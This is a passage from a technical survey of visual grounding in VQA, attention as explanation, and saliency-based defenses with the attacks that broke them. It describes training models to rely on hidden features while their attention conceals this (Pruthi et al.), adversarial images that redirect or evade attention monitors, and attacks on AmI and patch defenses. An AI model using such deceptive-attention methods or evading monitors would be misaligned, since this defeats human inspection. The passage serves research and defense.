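Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the gains came from regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. The more common answer to yes/no questions is "no" in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so anything that makes a model less likely to answer "no" will raise its test score, whether or not it makes better use of the image. Most of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where HINT raised accuracy from 41.1%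 to 65.2%. Accuracy on number questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, stayed below 14%.

As a further check, the researchers built a method that used no regions. It penalized the model for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong, on a fixed 1% of the training data. This method reached 48.9% accuracy. On ordinary VQA v2, where the usual answers stay the same, HINT and SCR both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain there, but they had fine-tuned on the whole training set, not just the examples with human maps.

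Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant. 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded, more than when the models were trained on irrelevant or random regions. Training on the regions people marked therefore improved the relevance map without improving the answers. A rise in accuracy is poor evidence that a method has found the right regions, unless training on random regions doesn't produce the same rise.

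*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) defended the general approach. It reported that the visual features given to these models often lacked the information that the annotations marked as present, so a method could direct a model to the correct object even when that object's features contained no evidence. Grounding methods worked much better once this was corrected. The negative result still holds for the gains it examined, but this finding suggests that grounding can help when the evidence reaches the model.

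### A region-removal test

A more direct test is to remove regions and see whether the answer changes. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, run each question three times: with all detected objects, with only those that annotators marked as relevant, and with only the others. If $\hat{a}$ is the model's answer in each run, the model passes on that question when

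$$\hat{a}_{\text{all}} = \hat{a}_{\text{relevant}} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{a}_{\text{all}} \neq \hat{a}_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

Take the street photograph and the question "Is the shop open?", and suppose that annotators marked only the door with its "closed" notice as relevant. Four imaginary models could respond as follows:

| Model | All objects | Door only | Everything except the door | Result |
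|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes | pass |
| B | no | no | no | fail |
| C | no | yes | yes | fail |
| D | yes | yes | no | pass |

Model A's answer depends on the door, as it should. Model B is also correct, but it gives the same answer without the notice, perhaps because "no" is common in its training data. Model C's answer depends on something besides the door. Model D misreads the notice and answers incorrectly, but it passes because its answer depends on the notice. A model that guessed at random in every run would pass a quarter of the time on yes/no questions.

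Reich and colleagues applied the test to GQA, a large set of questions with annotated objects. These four systems cover the range of results:

| Model | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, relevant only | Accuracy, irrelevant only | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 58.0% | 58.5% | 44.3% | 25.4% |
| UpDn with VisFIS, a grounding method | 60.0% | 63.7% | 43.3% | 32.6% |
| OSCAR+, pretrained on several datasets | 70.0% | 71.8% | 50.2% | 26.4% |
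| VLR, a symbolic system | 57.4% | 61.3% | 36.0% | 36.2% |

OSCAR+ was the most accurate model, but about 71% of its correct answers failed the test. It still answered half the questions correctly when every relevant object was removed.

The "relevant only" column is encouraging for filters. When a filter has human-quality relevance labels and deletes everything not labeled relevant, accuracy stays about the same or rises. Among the other models in the study, the largest loss was under four points. With good enough scores, a filter can remove much of an ordinary image with little loss of accuracy.

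Grounding also matters more when the usual answers change. On familiar distributions, UpDn gave 1.35 correct answers for every wrong one when it passed the test and 1.11 when it failed. When the distribution shifted, those ratios fell to 0.77 and 0.43. However, the test's annotations can be incomplete. If a question concerns a team's jersey and annotators marked only one player, a model can legitimately use a teammate's jersey to answer and still fail the test.

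### Attention on the evidence, but a wrong answer

Attention in newer models locates evidence better than the 2016 results suggest. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (*MLLMs Know Where to Look*, 2025) studied LLaVA-1.5 and three other models on TextVQA, where the answer is text in a photograph. They compared the attention inside the box containing that text with the average for boxes of the same size. That box received more attention than average in most layers, by a similar amount whether the model answered correctly or not.

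Many of the errors involved small text. When the text filled less than 0.5% of the image, LLaVA-1.5 answered 39.4% of questions correctly. Adding an enlarged crop of the correct area raised this to 70.0%. The model had attended to the right place, but the image was too coarse there for it to read the text.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found the same pattern in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. Deeper layers gave more attention to human-annotated evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that expectations from language can override what the image shows. In one case a model invented a connection between "logitech" and "nano receiver", probably because the terms often appear together in text.

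How well attention works as a filter depends heavily on the layer. Liu and colleagues measured how often an evidence token outranks a token without evidence, where 50% is chance. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, attention scored 59% when averaged over the first half of the layers and 80% over the second half. Their own method, which uses annotated examples to select the best layers, reached 85%. Even at 85%, an evidence token ranks below 15% of the irrelevant tokens on average, so a filter that keeps half of the tokens will usually keep the evidence, but one that keeps only 10% will often lose it. FastV ranks tokens after the second layer, in the half of the network where attention is less reliable at identifying evidence.

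High attention can also have little effect when it falls on an attention sink. *VisiPruner* (2025) found that visual sinks have unusually small value vectors, which hold the content that attention passes on. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reported that these tokens attract attention because of their own properties, whatever the text. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues partly corrected for this text-independent attention by dividing the attention for a question by the attention for a generic request to describe the image.

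Both teams used attention to improve answers. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues cropped the area with the highest relative attention, enlarged it and gave it to the model along with the original image. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA and from 42.4% to 62.3% on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images. When they chose the crop by CLIP similarity, the kind of score AMIA uses, TextVQA accuracy reached only 48.6%. Liu and colleagues dimmed the areas that received little attention, keeping at least half their brightness. This raised exact-match accuracy by 4.6 to 6.5 points on the Qwen and Gemma models.

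These gains don't transfer directly to a filter that deletes regions. A bad crop does limited harm when the model still has the full image, and a dimmed object is still visible. Liu and colleagues found that dimming too strongly removed useful context. Cropping helped little with questions about counting or relations, which can require several separate regions.

### Removing the object in question

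Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested whether recent open models depend on the object a question names. They took the questions whose correct answer was "yes" from POPE, a benchmark about whether an object is present. They then blacked out the object's pixels, blacked out the whole box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model still answered "yes".

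| Model | Original | Object black | Box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

A "yes" after masking can be a sensible guess, because blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its outline, and a baseball field makes a hidden glove likely. Replacing the object is a harder test because the image then shows a different object in that place. Models still answered "yes" between a quarter and two-thirds of the time. The models used the image, since accuracy fell to near chance without one, but their answers drew on the wider scene as well as the object.

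*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model does use the regions it points to. Its model has a component for locating visual evidence and scored 83.8% on V*. Masking the regions that received the most attention from that component cut accuracy by 47.3 points, while masking the same number of random regions cut it by 6.1. The difference from POPE is probably due to the questions as well as the model. A model can often guess which common objects are present from the rest of the scene, but it can rarely guess the small details that V* questions are about.

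Attention can also control the output directly. *Gaze Heads* (2026) identifies 100 attention heads that determine which region a model describes, and redirecting them changes the description. Model families whose vision encoder stayed frozen during training showed no comparable set of heads.

Evidence from inside the vision encoder is weaker. In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) corrupted images and restored one token at a time to see which ones recovered the original output. Across several models, a token's effect barely correlated with its overlap with the target object. In their main example, an influential token had an overlap score of 0.049, but a patch entirely inside an object 20 times its size would score about the same. Other influential tokens lay outside the target, which is plausible because encoders mix information between patches.

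Some current models crop and zoom in on regions as they reason. This makes their choices visible, but a good crop may not affect the answer. *CodeV* (2025) counts a correct answer as faithful if any crop contains the object the question is about, so a model could pass without using that crop to answer. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites several studies in which most of the gains from training models to use such tools came from the model's own ability, not from the returned crops.

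### What a filter can expect on ordinary images

A filter that uses a good scorer and removes only a small part of the image should usually keep the evidence needed to answer the question. It is more likely to remove evidence when it cuts more of the image, or when the question depends on small details or several regions. Even if the evidence remains, the model may not use it. An application therefore shouldn't present the highest-scoring region as the reason for an answer unless tests show that removing that region changes the answer.

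If the filter deletes the evidence, the user may get no warning. When Lan and colleagues blacked out 75% of each image and offered "unknown" as an answer, none of the seven models chose it more than 9% of the time. When they mixed in heavy noise instead, two models chose it about 80% of the time, so black regions seem especially unlikely to make a model answer "unknown". AMIA's added instruction could make this worse by presenting the black regions as irrelevant.

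Developers can test for these failures before they consider attackers. They can compare the filter with random masks of the same size, as Zhang and colleagues did for AMIA, using questions that cannot be answered from the rest of the scene. They can also delete the image regions known to contain the evidence. If accuracy barely falls, they cannot use the benchmark to tell whether the filter keeps the right regions.

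## Is attention an explanation, and can an image steer it?

Many token-pruning methods use text-to-image attention as their relevance score, but VQA models often attended heavily to regions that barely affected their answers. In 2019, language researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output, as many papers at the time claimed. These researchers worked mainly with small text models, whose attention weights they could overwrite, erase, or change by retraining.

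### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of which words matter, and moving it to different words should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their models used a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions and mixes information between words before the attention layer weighs them.

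The agreement test ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, which measures how much a small change to a word would change the output. The average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets with the BiLSTM, and from 0.48 to 0.84 with a simpler network that does not mix information between words. Mixing probably explains the gap, because the BiLSTM's vector at one word's position also carries content from other words.

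For the other test, they replaced only the attention weights in each trained model. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had attended to "waste", but alternative weights favoured "was" and the prediction stayed the same. Every dataset contained many such cases. The clearest exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

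Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures about the top few words, since their correlations cover every word in a text, including many irrelevant ones. This matters for filters because a top-k rule depends mainly on the top of the ranking.

### What the alternative weights can prove

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the conclusion drawn from the alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights set by hand may be ones that no trained model would produce. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. A yes/no classifier reduces a film review averaging 179 words to a single number, and many different weightings can give the same number.

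"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, one of which replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrained the model. On two news datasets, F1, an accuracy measure whose maximum is 1, fell by less than 0.01. Attention contributed too little on those datasets for them to settle whether it explains a model's predictions. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

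In another test, researchers trained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, attention varied widely between runs, which makes the alternative weights found for those records less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate a base model's predictions while attending elsewhere. The training minimized

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

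where TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions $\hat{y}$, KL measures how far apart their attention weights $\alpha$ are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On the film reviews, one such model scored an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.69. A model can therefore produce very different attention by itself and still make the same predictions.

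The last test checked whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler network that processes each word separately, and measured its F1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film-review sentences) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
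| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Ordinary attention helped the simple network on all four datasets, so it contains information about which words matter. The imitation models' attention was much less useful on three of them, and on both film-review datasets it was worse than weighting every word equally.

### Erasing the most attended items

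In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether a decision depends on the items with the highest attention. They trained classifiers to identify the topic of a question or the rating of a review, with five or ten possible answers. They then set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and compared the effect with that of erasing a random item. Erasing the top item usually had a larger effect. In their main models, which assign attention to whole sentences, the decision stayed the same after either erasure for 84% to 90% of documents.

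Next, Serrano and Smith erased items from the top of the ranking downward until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared attention with a gradient ranking, which is based on how sensitive the decision was to each attention weight. They tested 16 models that mixed information between words, and in ten of them the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention on most documents. In all 16, it needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without mixing, attention generally did as well as the gradient ranking or better.

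This is stronger evidence against attention as an explanation than against attention as a filter. Erasing the most attended items tests whether they are necessary for the decision, but a filter keeps those items and works if they are sufficient. For example, if a review states its verdict in three sentences, a model can reach the same decision without the most attended sentence or from that sentence alone.

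### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to rely on certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^{T} m)$$

Here $m$ marks the forbidden words, so $\alpha^{T} m$ is the total attention on them. The penalty is zero when that total is zero and grows without limit as the total approaches one.

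In one task, the model had to identify the gender of a biography's subject, and pronouns alone determined the correct label. BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, scored 100% with an average of 80.8% of its attention on the pronouns. After training with the penalty, it scored 99.9% with less than 0.001% of its attention on them. BERT scored only 72.8% without usable pronouns, so the retrained model must still have relied on them. The method worked less well on a sentiment task, where a BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%.

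The manipulated attention also misled people. Three graduate students looked at predictions from classifiers that used gender to tell physicians from surgeons. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights came from ordinary attention, and 0% when they came from manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated highlights nearly as trustworthy, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones.

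Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which the models could still rely on the pronouns while giving them little attention. When they forced a trained BiLSTM's attention on the pronouns to exactly zero, it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, because the information had moved to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. A network that could not mix words made the pronouns' vectors larger, which offset their tiny weights. Both could also happen in vision-language models, because their encoders mix information between patches and a token's contribution depends on its vector as well as its weight. The technique requires control of training, so an untrusted model supplier could use it, but an attacker who controls only an image could not.

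### Which claims survived

In text models that mix information between words, attention agrees only weakly with other measures of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this finding, and Serrano and Smith found the same effect of mixing in a different test. Attention weights are not arbitrary, since a separate network can use them, but they do not give the single true reason for a prediction, because trained models can make similar predictions with very different attention. Attention is therefore a noisy indicator of importance that works best when each vector still represents one word. These experiments give reason for caution about trusting attention in vision-language models, but none used images, so they do not measure how wrong it is there.

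### Altered inputs and manipulated saliency maps

Most of this dispute concerned whether attention describes a model's reasoning on ordinary inputs. Whether attention stays reliable when someone alters the input is a separate question. A score that always ranked the bottom of an image highest would explain nothing, but changing the pixels could not affect it. Conversely, an attacker may alter an image so that the model relies on a different region. Attention could then describe the model's reasoning accurately and still lead a filter to keep the wrong region.

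Researchers first studied such alterations in image classifiers, using saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the output, often with gradients. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) showed that image changes too small for a person to notice can produce very different maps while leaving the predicted label the same.

Dombrowski and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), showed that an attacker can choose the new map in advance. They searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimized

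$$\|h(x') - h^{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma \, \|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the saliency map, $g$ is the network's output, and $\gamma$ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. In one example, the new map displayed a sentence stating that someone had manipulated the explanation.

They traced the problem to curvature, which lets the gradient change direction sharply between two nearly identical images even when the output hardly changes. They derived an upper bound on how much a map can change, and reduced the effect by replacing the sharp corners in the network's activation functions with smooth curves. A security primitive would need a bound of this kind, but theirs covers gradient-based maps in classifiers, not attention in vision-language models.

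Attention could help a defender more than a gradient map because attention weights are part of the model's computation, so changing them may change the answer. A classifier doesn't use the gradient map to compute its output, so an attacker can change the map without changing the output. Jain and Wallace's results suggest that the protection from attention is weak, since the output often stayed almost the same when they shuffled the weights.

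### Recency bias and attention sinks in current models

Attention sinks are tokens that attract attention whatever the prompt, so they distort relevance scores even on unaltered images. Because attention weights sum to one, a head has to distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one likely reason why language models attend heavily to the first tokens of a sequence, which every later token can attend to.

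In *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found visual sinks in padding, the blank area added to fit an image to the shape the encoder expects. They also measured recency bias, the tendency of language models to attend more to later tokens. Visual tokens from the bottom of the image come last in the sequence, so that area receives extra attention whatever it shows.

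Their correction treats the attention on token $i$ as a product of the effects of position and content. They estimate the effect of position by fitting an exponential curve to attention over many images, and then divide by it:

$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{\mu e^{\sigma i/L}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of visual tokens, $\mu$ sets the height of the curve, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the recency bias. The method also sets the scores of padding tokens to zero. Suppose the shop name near the top of a street photograph receives attention of 0.02 and the road at the bottom receives 0.03. If typical attention at those positions is 0.01 and 0.03, the corrected scores are 2 and 1, so the shop name now ranks above the road.

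Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, keeping 128 of 576 visual tokens. The unpruned model averaged 63.1 over ten benchmarks. FastV averaged 59.6 without the correction and 62.5 with it, recovering 2.9 of the 3.5 points lost to pruning. The largest gain was on the object-presence benchmark POPE, where FastV's score rose from 72.0 to 83.1. All six pruning methods tested improved on average, though two gained only 0.4 points.

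The fitted curve cannot fully separate bias from content. If photographs tend to show their main subject in the lower half, some of the extra attention there reflects content, though the gains suggest that most of it is bias. An attacker could exploit the uncorrected bias without optimizing any pixels, by placing a hostile notice near the bottom of the picture.

Averaging over attention heads introduces another error. *HAP* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared heads within the same layer. Some attended to the same regions whatever the prompt, others spread their attention widely, and only some concentrated on regions that changed with the prompt. In three models, choosing tokens by average attention consistently gave worse results than choosing them by the single best head's attention.

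HAP scores each head by how much its attention varies with the text:

$$\text{PAQ} = \frac{I(V;T)}{H(V)}$$

$H(V)$ measures how widely the head spreads its attention over the visual tokens. $I(V;T)$ measures how much of that spread depends on which text token is attending. If a head places 90% of its attention on the sky for both "shop" and "open", its score is zero. If another head places 90% on the shop name and 10% on the "closed" notice for "shop", and the reverse for "open", its score is about 0.53.

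HAP then takes a weighted average of the heads, with weights proportional to $e^{\text{PAQ}}$. Because PAQ lies between 0 and 1, no head can receive more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the method reduces the influence of sinks but does not remove it. If the two heads in the example were the only ones, the one fixed on the sky would still supply 37% of the combined score.

With 32 of 576 visual tokens left, HAP still kept 99.1% of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model's performance on nine tasks, while FastV and SparseVLM each lost more than 15%. HAP also groups layers and reduces the number of tokens in stages, so the head weights may not account for the whole gain.

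Both corrections make attention a better guide on ordinary images, but neither is guaranteed to do so on an altered one. Dividing attention by a fixed curve does not remove the attention an attacker has added. PAQ favours heads whose attention changes from word to word, and a region optimized to attract attention from one word of the prompt would also produce such a change.

### Images that redirect attention

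*VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial images to protect privacy. It aims to hide the object in a chosen region from a vision-language model while preserving what the model says about the rest of the image. The perturbation lowers the attention that the region receives inside the vision encoder and shrinks the vectors that carry the region's content. The method needs white-box access to the encoder, but not to the language model's parameters.

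The researchers tested VIP on 1,000 photographs whose main object each model had recognized before the attack. Afterward, LLaVA-1.5 still detected the object in 1.7% of them, BLIP-2 in 6.1% and InstructBLIP in 10.5%. The researchers set no limit on the size of the perturbation in these runs, and it was sometimes visible in areas of flat colour. When they limited the change in each colour value to 20 steps out of 255, detection rose to 30.8% for BLIP-2 and 39.6% for InstructBLIP.

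The evidence that other answers stay accurate is much weaker. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues show examples but report no accuracy for questions about the rest of the image. They compare captions from before and after the attack and find an average cosine similarity between 0.30 and 0.51. Some difference between the captions is inevitable, because the hidden regions covered about 62% of the image on average.

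In *Do Not Leave a Gap*, Guesmi and Shafique (2026) retested VIP and found considerable damage outside the target. After the attack, captions still named between 42% and 62% of the objects they had named before. In one case, InstructBLIP stopped mentioning a person on a park bench but also described the scene as an abstract painting and added a fire hydrant. Guesmi and Shafique proposed a competing method, so they had an interest in VIP doing badly. In their table, the share of objects kept and the share of unsupported objects in the new captions add up to exactly 100% in 23 of 24 comparisons, although the definitions of the two measures do not require it. The second figure may therefore add little independent evidence.

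Their own method makes the region's vectors resemble those of the background instead of suppressing attention to the region. With white-box access and a limit of 51 steps out of 255, it removed the target object from 89–98% of captions and kept 77–86% of the objects originally named. An attacker can therefore hide an object without deliberately lowering attention to it, and a monitor that checks only for unusually low attention could miss the change.

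VIP's results also show that attention is only part of the mechanism. On InstructBLIP, lowering attention alone left 28.6% of objects detectable. Shrinking the vectors alone left 10.6%, almost the same as doing both. The reverse held on LLaVA-1.5, where lowering attention alone left 7.0% and shrinking the vectors alone left 58.3%.

The VIP study did not measure attention from the prompt to the image, which FastV and similar methods use to rank tokens, so it does not show that VIP can push a region out of the top $k$, as attacks on token selection try to do. Either way, a relevance filter could not undo VIP. If the region still ranked high, the filter would keep tokens that no longer describe the object, and if it ranked low, the filter would delete them.

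Some evidence suggests that prompt-to-image attention depends more on an image's edges and layout than on its texture and style. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase determines most of the edges and layout, while amplitude mainly affects texture and style. In *Forbid Your Attention*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) preserved one component at a time and compared the resulting attention in four models with the original. The similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86 with phase preserved, and between 0.41 and 0.44 with amplitude preserved. An attacker trying to shift attention should therefore get more from altering outlines than textures, though the comparison does not show how small an effective change could be.

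*Mirage in the Eyes* describes an attack that creates attention sinks in a model's reply to make it hallucinate, or describe things the image does not show. The attacker optimizes an image using the attention weights and internal vectors of an open model. The attack transferred to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, two commercial models from 2024, without access to their parameters. Across the tests, the largest increases were 10.9% in hallucinated sentences and 12.7% in hallucinated words. A filter that scores visual tokens before the reply begins cannot remove these sinks directly, because they are words the model has yet to write. It could weaken the attack only by discarding enough of the altered image.

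## Saliency-based defenses for image classifiers and the attacks that broke them

In 2018, before vision-language models were common, three groups published saliency-based defenses for image classifiers. The defenses scored parts of the network or the image and suppressed the suspicious parts. By 2020, other researchers had broken all three. These defenses and classifiers are now dated, but the reasons the defenses failed are relevant to any defense that scores parts of an image and acts on the scores.

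### AmI: comparing a network with a steered copy

Tao, Ma and colleagues (*Attacks Meet Interpretability*, 2018) introduced AmI, which detects adversarial images in face recognition. They reasoned that a network recognizes an ordinary face from features a person could name, such as the eyes and nose, while an adversarial image changes the network's output through other neurons.

AmI scores neurons instead of image regions. To find the neurons for the nose, Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses into a photograph and noted which neurons changed most. They then pasted the original nose into photographs of other people and noted which neurons changed least. They called the neurons in both groups "witnesses" for the nose. Each feature had fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons.

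AmI then runs a second copy of the network that weakens the other neurons and strengthens the witnesses. A witness with value $v$ becomes

$$v' = \epsilon v + \left(1 - e^{-(v - \min)/(\beta\sigma)}\right) v$$

where $\min$ is the lowest value, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values in that layer, and $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the effect. The paper gives them as 1.15 and 60. If the original network and the steered copy name different people, AmI flags the image as adversarial.

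Tao and colleagues reported that AmI caught 94% of adversarial images across seven attacks and wrongly flagged 9.9% of ordinary images. Feature squeezing, a leading detector at the time, caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%.

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concluded that it is not. He didn't need to design an attack specifically for AmI. He picked a wrong person at random, optimized an image until the original network identified it as that person with high confidence, and then checked whether AmI's steered copy of the network made the same mistake. He repeated this process until it did.

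This procedure always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI flagged none of the final images, although it flagged 9.9% of ordinary photographs. Carlini also kept each colour value within 0.01 of the original on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the limit in most earlier work. His result covers untargeted attacks, in which any wrong name counts as a success.

AmI failed because it checks whether two networks give the same answer, and both can identify the same wrong person. A region filter that compared a model's answers before and after removing a region would have the same weakness, because an attacker would only need an image that produced the same wrong answer both times.

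Carlini's result is also compatible with a high detection rate. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a median of 25 attempts would imply a success rate of about 3% per attempt. AmI could then catch 97% of individual adversarial images and still fail to stop any attacker who had a copy of it and could test images privately, discarding the ones it caught.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, partly defended AmI. They reproduced Carlini's result with $\beta = 60$, but when they lowered $\beta$ to 5, AmI detected every image that had evaded it at 60. A lower $\beta$ strengthens the witnesses more. For a witness three standard deviations above the minimum, the formula multiplies its value by about 1.20 when $\beta$ is 60 and by 1.60 when it is 5.

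This doesn't show that the detector is robust. The images had passed a check at $\beta = 60$, and Ma and colleagues don't report trying a new attack on the retuned version. They also don't give its false-positive rate, although stronger steering could make the two networks disagree more often on ordinary faces.

Ma and colleagues also found that, with the published setting, AmI caught only 19% of the images in one patch test, compared with the 97% that Tao and colleagues had reported. They could match the published figures only by varying $\beta$ from 8 to 19 depending on the attack, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack is coming.

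### Digital watermarking and local gradient smoothing

The other two defenses try to remove an adversarial patch, the small area of an image that a patch attack alters. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, treated the patch as a watermark. Later papers call his method digital watermarking, although it removes a mark instead of adding one.

Hayes observed that an adversarial patch dominates the classifier's decision, so the saliency map contains a dense cluster over the patch. In ordinary photographs, the influential pixels are more spread out. His defense computes the saliency map, closes small gaps in the influential areas, ignores areas below a certain size, and blacks out the larger ones. Like Gradient Token Masking, it removes what influences the output most.

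On the classifier VGG-19, the defense restored the correct label for 98.0% of successful attacks when the patch covered 2% of the image and pushed the classifier toward a chosen wrong label with 90% confidence. That rate fell to 63.0% when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, because the weaker attack was fainter in the saliency map and harder to detect.

Hayes then bypassed his own defense by spreading out the altered pixels. The attacker always changes 2% of the image's pixels, but each row of the table lets him scatter them over a different share of the image.

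| Area over which the attacker scatters the pixels | Successful attacks that the defense reversed |
|---|---|
| 2% of the image | 98.0% |
| 5% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 29.9% |
| Whole image | 4.6% |

This attacker had to estimate the defense's settings. However, scattering pixels over the whole image goes beyond the small patch the defense was meant to stop. Hayes concluded that an attacker confined to a small area could not get past the defense.

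The defense also cut VGG-19's accuracy on ordinary images from 74.2% to 65.4%. In a larger test on 50,000 images, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, found that it cut Inception v3's accuracy on clean images from 75.6% to 52.8%. The defended classifier was more accurate, at 67.7%, on images with an adversarial patch covering 2% of the area. Naseer and colleagues explain that without a patch, the saliency map highlights the real object, so the defense damages that instead.

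Their own defense, local gradient smoothing (LGS), avoids this problem by ignoring the classifier. It looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because adversarial patches tend to look like coloured noise. If $g(x)$ measures how sharply the image changes at each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the defense outputs

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \lambda g(x))$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Before this step, LGS divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets $g$ to zero in blocks whose average is low. Smooth areas therefore stay unchanged, while noisy areas turn dark.

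LGS lowered Inception v3's accuracy on clean images by about 4.6 points, to 71.1%. With patches covering 2%, 3% and 4% of the image, accuracy was 70.9%, 69.8% and 69.4% with LGS, and 11.0%, 2.8% and 0.8% without a defense. Naseer and colleagues also tried an attack intended for defenses that preprocess the image, which succeeded 18% of the time against LGS and 88% of the time against the undefended classifier.

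In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues attacked both defenses again. They used the original classifiers, VGG-19 for digital watermarking and Inception v3 for LGS, and allowed patches only in the corners of the image. They first ran a standard attack that ignored the defense, then one that took it into account. The table shows the defended classifier's accuracy on attacked images.

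| Defense | Attack | 42 × 42 pixels | 52 × 52 pixels | 60 × 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital watermarking | Ignores the defense | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Accounts for it | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| LGS | Ignores the defense | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Accounts for it | 14% | 5% | 3% |

The first and third rows roughly reproduce the published results, so the original measurements were correct. The other two rows show that those measurements were a poor guide to how well the defense works against an attacker who knows of it. Those two rows also contradict Hayes's conclusion, because Chiang and colleagues kept every altered pixel inside one small square. The accuracy left under LGS is close to what Naseer and colleagues measured with no defense, although the two papers used different attacks.

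### Why blocked gradients look like security

A white-box attacker usually optimizes an image by following gradients, repeatedly changing the pixels slightly in the most useful direction. A defense can make this fail by hiding that direction, even though the adversarial images still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Any rule that drops regions can hide useful changes from a gradient-based attack. Suppose a filter blacks out a parked car in a street photograph because its score is 0.030 and the lowest score kept is 0.040. A tiny change to the car's pixels leaves the car black, so the model's answer doesn't change and the gradient for those pixels is zero. A standard attack would therefore leave the car alone, even though a larger change that raised its score above 0.040 would bring the car back into the picture and push another region out.

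*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on blocked or unreliable gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, under the conditions each defense's paper had set.

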